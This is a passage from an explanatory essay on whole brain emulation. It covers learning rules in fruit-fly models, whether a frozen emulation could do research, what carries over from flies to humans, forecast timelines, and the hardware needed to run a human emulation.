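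The model's learning depended on many choices Asis made by hand. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis delivered the punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly. Unmodified, the model responded to every smell in nearly the same way, so it could not learn about one smell in particular. Asis fixed this by reversing the effect of 44 neurons and making one class of connection eight times stronger. Making it six times stronger instead cut the learning roughly in half. Asis could not test reward learning, because sugar activated none of the model's 307 reward-related dopamine neurons.

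Minnick and colleagues had a similar problem with their model of the brain and nerve cord. Without adjustments, training on one smell reduced the response to both tested smells by 18–19%. When they weakened the synapses that had made too many Kenyon cells active, the response to the trained smell fell by 31–36%. The response to a smell that activated none of the same receptors fell only 13–28% as much, depending on the strength of the training. In its simulated body, the trained fly turned away from a smell it had previously approached.

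Both models suggest that an emulation can't learn properly until its ordinary activity is about right. Plasticity rules take firing rates as input, so errors in those rates cause errors in what the emulation remembers.

Neither model shows how long a fly's memories should last. When Asis paused training for the length of 30 trials, the synapses kept 74% of their weakening, but this figure follows from the recovery rate Asis had chosen (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). The experiments were also short, with the longest continuous series covering about three and a half minutes of simulated time.

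Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the male fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial neural network and trained its 25.6 million connections by standard machine learning. The network correctly answered 93% of new addition problems with sums up to 100, compared with 68% for networks with shuffled wiring. This shows that fly wiring is a useful layout for a learning system, but it doesn't show how flies learn. The training ignored the synapse counts and gave every connection a new strength, which would erase an individual's memories.

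### How small errors could build up

If an update rule is slightly wrong, each error may be tiny, but the brain applies the rule again and again. How fast the total error grows depends on whether the individual errors cancel out. As an example with invented numbers, a synapse might change 100 times a day, with an error of 0.1% of its strength each time. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of changes, to about 1% after a day and 19% after a year. If they all go in the same direction, the total reaches 10% after a day and 100% after ten days.

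Feedback can make this better or worse. A synapse that is too strong makes the next neuron fire more, which under many learning rules strengthens the synapse further. Real neurons have mechanisms that push their overall activity back towards a normal level, and an emulation would need those too.

Asis's experiments include an example of an error that shows up only later. The simulated fly walked towards a smell and received a punishment on arrival, which slowed it from 2.14 to about 0.2 millimetres a second. Asis then reversed the order, giving dopamine before the smell, which should undo the learning. Asis tried this with two rules, one that could only weaken synapses and one that could also strengthen them, depending on the timing. After the first round of punishment, the two flies behaved almost identically, so a test that stopped after the first 20 seconds of training would have passed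 both rules. But the fly whose rule could strengthen synapses returned to nearly full speed in all four cycles, while the other reached at most 0.95 millimetres a second in the first cycle and 0.32 in later ones.

The memo compares a human emulation with slightly wrong update rules to a person on long-term medication. Antidepressants such as SSRIs change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects thinking, and lack of sleep badly disrupts the storage of new memories. By contrast, some patients can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue. The memo concludes that moment-to-moment processing is fairly robust, while update rules are sensitive to small molecular changes. An emulation might therefore stay coherent and recognisable while its learning,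 moods and personality changed. It might also end up in a state that no living brain could reach, with unpredictable results.

This analogy has weaknesses. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition within minutes, which affects firing as well as learning, so their effects don't show that update rules are the sensitive part. Drugs and sleep loss also act on a brain whose other mechanisms still work and can compensate. Nobody has measured how wrong an update rule can be before a person, or even a mouse, becomes noticeably different.

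It is also unclear what an emulation should match over long periods. Two perfect copies of the same person would have different experiences and soon think different thoughts, so being faithful over months can't mean doing exactly what the original would have done. A more sensible standard is that the copy should differ from the original no more than two perfect copies would differ from each other. Researchers could test this in flies by training many animals and many runs of a model in the same way, but a human original would no longer be alive for comparison.

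### Whether a frozen emulation could do research

Leaving out long-term plasticity would avoid the problem of wrong update rules, but the copy could not form new lasting memories. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if the "factored cognition" hypothesis is true, though he was very unsure whether it is. The hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces and solving each one quickly, without knowing much about the rest.

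Byrnes argued that frozen emulations would not be good for much. He agreed that people can do impressive things without changing their synapses, such as immediately answering questions about an upside-down purple tree they have never imagined before. But he compared this to what GPT-4, then a leading language model, could already do. He thought people differed in being able to work something out over hours, days and weeks, by building new knowledge on other new knowledge. A frozen copy of the physicist Ed Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but could not write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten does.

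Another commenter asked whether a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, scanned just before the exam and run without plasticity, would do as well as the original, and suspected that it would. Byrnes had no strong opinion, because he thought most of the relevant learning had happened in the months of practice before the exam. Some might also happen during the exam, but possibly so little that the copy could still get a decent score.

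The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Under both, a frozen expert might solve problems that take a few hours and draw on existing skills. They differ on how much of research consists of such problems. Checking a step in a proof might be one, but deciding which of ten approaches is worth a year's work usually depends on months spent on the subject.

A frozen emulation couldn't form lasting memories, but it could write down what it had tried and read its notes later, which could help. Language models work in a similar way, since their weights normally stay fixed during a task and they rely on the text in their context window. They have improved so much since 2023 that GPT-4's limits are no longer good evidence of what a frozen system can do. But a language model can process hundreds of pages at once, while a person can keep only a few items in mind. A frozen emulation would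 therefore have to reread its notes constantly, and it would never become more familiar with them.

### What people with amnesia can do

People with severe amnesia are the nearest real comparison. Many have damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of facts and events. Their working memory, which holds a little information for immediate use, is often normal. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* reports that the patient H.M. could repeat a short series of digits if nothing distracted him. Patients can also draw on old knowledge, so, like other people, they remember sentences better than random lists of words.

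General intelligence can also survive amnesia. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* describes three patients with an average IQ of 92 and an average score of 64 on a memory scale. The population average on both is 100. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that K.C., who developed profound amnesia after a motorcycle accident, still had normal intelligence, working memory and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). He also retained most of the facts he had learned before the accident.

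These results fit the idea that a frozen emulation could handle short problems, but other findings suggest that it might struggle to imagine the future, which would make it hard to plan a project. According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, K.C. seemed unable to imagine his own future. When someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

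Performance may suffer even on some very short tasks. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* concludes that people need an intact hippocampus to remember accurately, even for a short time, how things relate to each other. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they looked at pictures they had seen before. When an object had moved, healthy people looked longer at the change, even if they weren't aware of it, but people with amnesia did not. Much of mathematics and science consists of keeping track of relations, so remembering them could matter more for research than repeating digits.

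Comparing a frozen emulation to a person with amnesia could lead us to overestimate or underestimate its abilities. People with amnesia still have plasticity in the rest of their brains, so H.M. and others could learn some motor skills through practice, such as drawing while looking in a mirror. A frozen emulation could not learn even those. But it would have a complete hippocampus, which could still retrieve old memories and might still combine them to imagine new situations, so it might plan better than H.M. did.

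None of these studies asked patients to solve olympiad problems or do original research. A closer test would be to give mathematicians a sedative that temporarily stops them from forming memories, then measure how well they solve new problems with and without notes. Such drugs also make people drowsy, so a poor score would be hard to interpret. A good score would support the case for frozen emulations on tasks that last a few hours.

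## From small animals to a human brain: what carries over and how long it may take

A human brain is much larger than a fly's, but researchers could handle the difference in size with more microscopes and computers. The fly models also rely on what biologists have learned from living flies over decades, and much of that knowledge doesn't apply to people.

### What carries over

Scanning methods carry over best. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons points out that cutting, imaging and tracing work in much the same way in every species, so the remaining problems are mostly scale, cost and labour. A fly is even harder to scan than a mouse in one respect, because its finer nerve fibres need sharper images.

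Simulation software carries over too, since the equations for a point neuron or a compartment model have the same form in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, which shows that software can handle a network of human size. But Lu's team estimated the connections from brain scans with voxels three millimetres wide, each covering about two million neurons on average, so the simulation doesn't copy any individual's wiring.

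Most of the numbers in the equations have to be measured again. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues treats glutamate as inhibitory, but it is the main excitatory neurotransmitter in the human brain. Keeping the fly's rule would turn most of the cortex's excitatory synapses into inhibitory ones. Mammals also differ from each other. Wildenberg and colleagues found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than their counterparts in mice. Researchers can measure some of the values for human neurons in tissue removed during surgery, because slices of it stay alive long enough for them to inject current into single cells and test the connections between pairs.

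Controlling behavior through hand-picked neurons doesn't carry over to a human brain. Eon's fly can turn and groom because earlier experiments had shown which descending neurons trigger those actions. Nobody knows of a human neuron that triggers the next step of a proof, and there probably isn't one. Recordings from three patients showed single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to particular word meanings, but these neurons' activity also depended on the rest of the sentence.

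Getting answers from a human emulation may still be manageable. People with Neuralink's brain implant control a cursor through 1,024 electrodes, at up to 8 bits per second, after software has been trained to interpret their neural activity. An emulated person could help calibrate similar software by imagining movements on request, but only if the emulation were already good enough to understand the request.

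### Recordings from living brains

Recordings of neural activity cover a much smaller share of the neurons in larger brains. Researchers have recorded from about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain at once. In mice, they have recorded from about a million of the 70 million neurons, all near the surface, because tissue scatters light and blurs anything deeper than 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, a single high-density probe picks up around 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every neuron in a human brain to remain "permanently out of reach".

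They suggest working around this by learning, in small animals, how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its activity, then using that relationship to infer the activity of human neurons from a scan. Whether that works depends on how similar the relationship is across species. Given the differences in glutamate and synapse numbers, researchers will probably have to relearn at least part of the relationship in mammals. They could start with small blocks of tissue like the MICrONS sample, for which both wiring and activity have been recorded.

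A new project at Stanford instead records the whole human brain coarsely. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data in total from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. One type of scanner measures blood oxygen and flow at millimetre resolution, and another measures the brain's magnetic fields at millisecond resolution. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers in the first experiments watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will test the model on conditions left out of its training.

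Stanford's "digital twin" would be a simulation, not an emulation, because it learns to predict brain signals without copying the neurons and synapses that cause them. A cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so many different circuits could produce the same averages. The institute hopes that matching both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will make the model infer finer detail, comparable to recordings from inside the skull. Even if it does, the model won't contain any volunteer's wiring. The data could still be useful for emulation, because if researchers one day scanned a volunteer's brain after death, they could check the copy against 140 hours of recordings.

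### Why a fly is an easier case

Biologists can find the same neuron in almost every fly. For example, MN9, the motor neuron for feeding, has a similar position, shape and job from fly to fly. One laboratory can therefore record its activity, a second can silence it and a third can map its synapses, all in different flies, and a modeller can combine the results.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that even worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to 40–50% of their synaptic connections. But mostly the same neurons touch each other in each worm, and this shared layout may be enough for typical behaviours such as crawling.

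Two human cortices have the same broad areas and types of cell, but no such neuron-by-neuron match exists between them. Researchers can combine data from many people to learn how a type of neuron responds, but not to learn what one person knows. If they averaged the connection strengths of a person who speaks only Finnish and a person who speaks only Korean, the resulting model would probably speak neither language.

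Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough, so they won't preserve one person's memories and personality. A generic emulation could be useful for studying brain diseases. But to do alignment research, it would have to learn everything an alignment researcher knows, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

### Testing whether a copy reasons like the original

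Evaluators would have to collect their evidence before the scan, because the original would not survive it. One possible test is to split a large set of unpublished research problems randomly into two halves. The original solves the first half over several weeks, explaining each step aloud. The copy would remember those problems, so it gets the second half. Other experts solve both halves, to show whether one is harder.

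The evaluators would then compare how the copy and the original tackle problems, which mistakes they make and which ideas they abandon. The copy should resemble the original more closely than the other experts do. It should also differ from the original no more than the original's own work varies from week to week.

A language model trained on the researcher's notes and conversations might also pass such a test. Evaluators could make this less likely by asking about events that a friend can confirm but nobody wrote down. They could also compare the copy's neural activity with recordings from the original. Another check would be to give the original a mild sedative before the scan, then simulate the drug's effect on the copy's receptors and see whether its thinking slows in the same way.

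An afternoon of testing wouldn't show that the copy can work reliably for a month. The test has to last about as long as the work the copy is meant to do. The original person can't provide a month of behaviour after the scan to compare with the copy's, so the best available comparison would be how much the person's judgement changed over months before the scan.

Researchers could try something simpler in animals first. The report on the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a proposal to copy the simplest suitable set of neurons and verify that the copy has captured a memory. Participants voted it second, and it received a $2,000 grant. In a mouse version, a team might train 20 mice, each on one of two mazes chosen by coin toss, then scan them all. A second team would test the copies to work out which maze each mouse had learned, without being told.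 The chance of guessing all 20 correctly is about one in a million. Success would show that the scans had captured something the individual animals had learned, which none of the fly models has shown.

### When researchers expect a human emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap based its dates mainly on computing power. It listed several levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain, estimated how much computing power each would need, and extrapolated when computers would be powerful enough. The date therefore depended on which level would be sufficient. The roadmap also distinguished a generic brain, typical of its species, from a copy of an individual's brain. Sandberg later built a probabilistic model that assigned ranges to the uncertain quantities and sampled from them many times to produce a range of possible dates.

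Worries about AI led some people to look for faster routes to emulation. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, by 2028. He thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost under $100 million. The optimistic estimate for the microscopes alone is 40 times that. He wanted to train transformers, the type of network behind language models, to learn the brain's structure, and suggested giving them unlimited memory for past activity to capture plasticity. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

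Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast, based on dozens of conversations with experts and on technology trends. He expects an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the 2090s.

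The budget of tens of billions of dollars for an entire human emulation looks low even by Schons's own numbers. He estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so the budget would be enough only if prices fell a lot.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave the same range of three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fly, and called human emulation "likely a few decades away". The institute was reporting on the project that Schons led, and its researcher Anton Arkhipov is one of the co-authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

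| Forecast | When | What it counts as an emulation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, 2023 | human by 2028 | apparently one person, with memories | proposal in a talk |
| davidad, 2023 | human before 2040, with unlimited funding | one person, probably unable to learn | technical plan |
| Schons, 2026 | fly or zebrafish 2029–2034, mouse in the 2030s, human by the late 2040s | generic, with plasticity | expert conversations and trends |
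| Allen Institute, 2026 | fly and zebrafish 2029–2034, human in a few decades | a copy of the neural system; personality and learning unspecified | same project as Schons |
| Rough estimate for a world with AGI, 2026 | six months to more than a year after AGI | one person, able to learn | adding up steps that must happen in order |

Schons lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation needs, but doesn't specify how long the emulation should stay faithful. A forecast for a personal copy that can learn and work for months would presumably be later than the late 2040s, unless AI changes the pace.

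### How earlier forecasts turned out

The worm is the obvious reason for doubt, because researchers had its wiring and enough computing power by 1986 but still don't have a faithful emulation of it 40 years later. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, nearly seven times as many as a worm has.

Researchers have tried several times to simulate the worm C. elegans. Zanichelli and colleagues mention comprehensive models that were planned in the late 1990s but never built. A 2005 project simulated the worm's motor control but had to use machine learning to fill in missing values. Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, was meant to use light to control and record neurons, but the tools were immature. OpenWorm, which also began in 2011, got as far as simulating basic crawling.

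Schons thinks critics read too much into this history, because the worm is unusually difficult to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can track. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in worms held still and under a third in worms that move freely. A larval zebrafish has hundreds of times more neurons but is transparent and easy to keep still.

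This is a good defence of the zebrafish and fly forecasts, but it doesn't help the human one. If worm emulation stalled because researchers had too few recordings, human emulation could stall for the same reason, since human brains are much harder to record than worms' nervous systems.

Progress with the fruit fly has been more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues published their model in 2024, the same year as the whole-brain map it used. They could test it so quickly because biologists had spent decades working out what individual fly neurons do.

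The Blue Brain Project is a clearer case of a failed promise. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme that he helped to launch, ran from 2013 to 2023 without building one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe what Blue Brain did achieve, a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex, or about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The model reproduced some responses to touch and the results of some experiments in which researchers had switched neurons off.

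Blue Brain had no wiring map. Its modellers placed artificial neurons at realistic densities, connected those whose branches came close together, and then removed connections until the totals matched measurements. They were modelling part of a young rat's cortex, but filled other gaps with data from mice, adult rats and other parts of the cortex. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was only statistically realistic. Such a model can produce plausible activity without containing anything a particular rat had learned.

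Forecasts about scanning have sometimes been too pessimistic. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, because of expansion microscopy, barcoding and PATHFINDER. But even shorter-term forecasts can slip. Schons expected the full zebrafish connectome in 2026, but it was still unfinished in September.

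Scanning has improved faster than our understanding of how neurons process their inputs, so forecasts for a human wiring map deserve more confidence than forecasts for a working emulation.

### If AGI comes first

AGI may well arrive before any of this. At the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, Lisa Thiergart said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. That would be 2028, a year before the earliest date Schons gives for an accurate fly emulation. Her estimate no longer looks extreme, because AI has advanced quickly since then.

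An AGI could take over most of the thinking in emulation research, including the proofreading, the modelling and the design of experiments. A rough estimate from 2026 still puts the first human emulation at least six months after AGI, and more likely over a year. Three steps take up most of the time:

1. **Learning how neurons change.** Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature.
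2. **Testing the whole method on mice.** Even an optimistic round of scanning, modelling and comparing takes about two months, and the first round may fail.
3. **Scanning a human brain.** Fixing, expanding and staining the tissue takes several weeks, and the imaging time depends on the number of microscopes.

The steps have to happen roughly in this order. A mouse model needs at least a first version of the rules for how neurons change, and it would be reckless to destroy a person's brain using a method that hasn't worked in mice. A cautious team might also want to try the method on monkeys first.

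The six-month figure depends on everything working the first time and on someone spending about $10 billion on equipment. Even that may not be enough. At $250,000 each, $10 billion buys 40,000 microscopes, and if a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, the imaging alone would last almost five months. The schedule therefore also depends on microscopes that are several times cheaper and factories that can make them quickly. The world currently produces a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year.

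One reply is that better AI would also reduce the time spent on experiments. It could choose more informative experiments, so researchers would need fewer. Better algorithms might make molecular simulations efficient enough to replace some experiments. Robots could run thousands of experiments in parallel.

Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of steps that depend on each other. Chemistry and physics determine how long many of these steps take. Suppose a two-year programme consists of 16 months of analysis and eight months of waiting for cells and tissue. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the programme still takes just over eight months.

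AI could help more by reducing the number of trials. If the first mouse trial succeeds, the total might come close to six months, but five trials of two months each would alone take ten months. Some checks also can't be hurried, because finding out how a living mouse's memories change over three months takes three months. Nobody has completed any of the three steps, so over a year seems more realistic than six months.

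Researchers could also do some of the work before AGI arrives. The 2026 estimate includes a guess that everything the field does before then would save only about two weeks if AGI is three years away, and three months if it is 20 years away, because AGI would quickly surpass most of the earlier research. That seems right for software and theory, but it may be too pessimistic for experiments on living neurons and mice, because these take the most calendar time and AGI could still use old results.

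## The hardware one human emulation would need

Besides a brain scan and a complete set of update rules, an emulation needs a computer large enough to run it. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations (additions or multiplications) a second. The range is so wide because nobody knew how much detail an emulation needs, and this is still unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the question by working out what two particular designs would require.

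### Two designs and what they cost

The simple design uses point neurons, like the fly model by Shiu and colleagues. The detailed design gives each neuron five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse a store of neurotransmitter that runs down during a burst of spikes. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each emulated second takes 10,000 steps.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sets out the arithmetic for the detailed design. Updating a synapse takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second. Updating a neuron takes 345 per step, or 3.45 million a second. For a whole human brain, that comes to:

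synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3,450,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

The synapses account for 98% of the work because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

Simulating a point neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with 3,450 for the five-compartment neuron. How much computation this saves depends on how the computer handles the synapses.

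| Operations a second | Simple design | Detailed design |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| All synapses, updated at every step | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| All synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total, updating at every step | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total, updating only when a spike arrives | 2–5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The figures for simple synapses assume four operations per step, or 12 for each arriving spike. Both designs assume that neurons fire once a second on average.

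If the computer updates every synapse at every step, using simpler neurons and synapses only halves the computation needed. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the detailed design needs roughly 100 times as much computation as the simple one, and almost all of the difference comes from the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an accurate model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would require 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

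Both designs describe an emulation that couldn't learn anything lasting, because neither includes long-term plasticity. They also leave out glia, neuromodulators, and the possibly large amount of computation needed to fit the model to data before it runs.

### Skipping the synapses that have nothing to do

The standard unit for AI hardware is the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware that matches the performance of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

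Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a human emulation might run on a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s have a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That peak depends on tensor cores, circuits that multiply the large, dense grids of numbers used in AI models. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so an emulation would have to use each chip's ordinary circuits, which perform 67 trillion operations a second. Colossus would then reach only 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about half of what the detailed design needs. Doing all the arithmetic would take 209,000 H100s.

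Moving the data would be even harder. If each synapse has 16 bytes of data and the computer reads all of it 10,000 times a second, it has to read 27 exabytes every second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take 9 million chips. Reusing data might reduce the number tenfold, to 900,000.

Nearly all of this reading is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses carry no spike in 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. Between spikes, the quantities in the synapse model fade along a known curve, so the computer can wait until the next spike and then calculate how much they have faded. Programmers call this event-driven simulation. For example, if a quantity fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds and the last spike arrived 200 milliseconds ago, the computer multiplies the old value by e⁻², or about 0.135, instead of taking 2,000 small steps.

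Handling one spike at one synapse this way takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, the synapses need 800 times less arithmetic than before, and at three spikes a second, 270 times less. The saving for the whole emulation is smaller because the neurons' voltages change continuously, so the computer must still update them at every step. Even with perfect efficiency, the total falls by a factor of only 44.

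In practice, it would fall less. When a neuron fires, its 2,000 or so target synapses are scattered across memory, and today's chips read scattered data slowly. Many of the targets are also on other chips, so the spike has to cross a network. The memo estimates an overall saving of 10 to 50 times and describes the lower end as easier to defend. No published test covers event-driven simulation on tens of thousands of chips, so the true saving could be outside this range.

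### Why memory sets the number of chips

Skipping a synapse saves arithmetic but not memory, because the computer still has to store the synapse's strength and where it leads. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An emulation that can learn also has to store recent activity at each synapse, which brings the total to about 5 petabytes.

Storing some of the numbers at half precision would reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes. Half precision keeps only about three decimal digits, which could interfere with learning. If experience strengthens a synapse by 0.01% at a time, rounding erases each change and the synapse never gets stronger. Keeping the learning-related numbers at full precision would bring the total back up to 4.5 petabytes.

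An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 of them. The arithmetic would take closer to 10,000, so most of the chips would be needed only for their memory. The memo gives a figure of about 5,000 for the arithmetic because its calculation mistakenly counts the gain from half precision twice.

Memory speed could still be a problem. If neurons fire once a second, simulating the synapses means reading and writing about 11 petabytes per second. If scattered memory access reaches only a tenth of a chip's peak speed, that alone would take 36,000 H100s, and more if neurons fire faster.

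Carlsmith reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. This works when a program can regenerate the wiring from a rule, but a scanned person's wiring follows no such rule, so the computer has to store it. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues, which used 14,000 chips, averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, according to Schons. That is less than a third of the number in the estimates above.

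Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do 42,400 times as many operations a second as Japan's Earth Simulator could in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Still, its 5.4 petabytes would be enough for one human emulation that can learn. Its speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second would also be enough on paper if event-driven simulation cut the computation needed by a factor of 25, but not if it cut it by a factor of only 10.

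### From 10,000 to 40,000 chips

According to the memo, one emulation running at normal speed would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

| Case | Synapse data | H100s needed to hold it | Memo's rounded figure | Cost per hour at the rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning, learning data at full precision | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | – | about $112,000 (unrounded) |
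| No pruning (pessimistic) | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning (central) | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning (optimistic) | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The central figure of 20,000 chips depends on pruning, which means deleting the model's weakest synapses. A brain has a few strong synapses and many weak ones, so deleting the weakest half might change little. Engineers routinely prune artificial neural networks, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves correctly afterwards. Pruning also seems riskier for an emulation that learns, because learning might later strengthen a synapse that is weak now. Until someone tests it, the unpruned figure of about 44,000 is a better starting point. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but assumes the simplest possible neurons, so the agreement is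 a coincidence.

The number of synapses affects the hardware needed even more than pruning does. If a human brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, the unpruned data would fill more than 250,000 H100s, which would cost about $500,000 an hour.

Newer chips have more memory, so the emulation would need fewer of them. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the B300 now brings in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share has fallen below 10%. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 of them could hold the unpruned 3.5 petabytes. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents because it runs AI models faster, so the emulation would still use about 30,000 H100-equivalents, down from 44,000. If rental prices follow performance, it would cost around $60,000 an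 hour.

Pruning would also save less on these chips. A B300 is only slightly faster than an H100 at the ordinary arithmetic a brain model needs, so the calculations would still take at least 8,000 B300s even if memory were no longer the limit. That is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so the memo's central figure is close to the minimum for current chips, unless event-driven simulation works better than expected.

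### How many copies the world could run

The memo takes its figures for the world's computing power from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicted about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One percent of that is 400,000, enough for 20 emulations if each needs 20,000.

More recent figures suggest that the forecast was about right. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled during 2025. If it has kept growing at that rate, it passed 40 million in mid-November 2026.

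| Hardware per emulation | Copies on 1% of the March 2026 total | Copies on 1% of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (aggressive pruning) | 20 | 40 |
| 20,000 (moderate pruning) | 10 | 20 |
| 30,000 (no pruning, B300s) | 6 | 13 |
| 44,000 (no pruning, H100s) | 4 | 9 |
| 400,000 (every synapse updated at every step) | 0 | 1 |

A single company could run some emulations too, but each would take up a noticeable share of its hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One emulation without pruning would have used 2.6% of that capacity if it ran on H100s, or 1.8% if it ran on B300s.

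These numbers will have changed by the time anyone has a human brain to emulate. If the world total kept tripling every year, 1% of it would be enough for more than 1,000 unpruned emulations by the end of 2030. But such growth requires ever larger investments, and AI developers will want the same chips.

### Brain-like chips

Some chips are designed to work more like a brain. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a system Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

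Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 75 Hala Points, but matching the number of synapses would take about 1,300, because the system has only about 110 synapses per neuron. Brain-like chips therefore face the same shortage of memory as ordinary ones. They also suit simple spiking neurons best. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that neurons with several compartments are hard to convert to an event-driven form because they change continuously. Brain-like chips could make a simple emulation much cheaper, but only if simple neurons turn out to be faithful enough.

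### The optimistic case

Carlsmith studied how much computing power it would take to do everything a brain can do, without necessarily copying how the brain does it. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusted most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform the same tasks, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as processing images, and scales up the computing power they use to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the laws of physics.

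He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists a similar estimate by Eric Drexler of less than 10¹⁵, which he reached by comparing AI systems with the brain areas that do similar jobs. It also lists a higher estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons.

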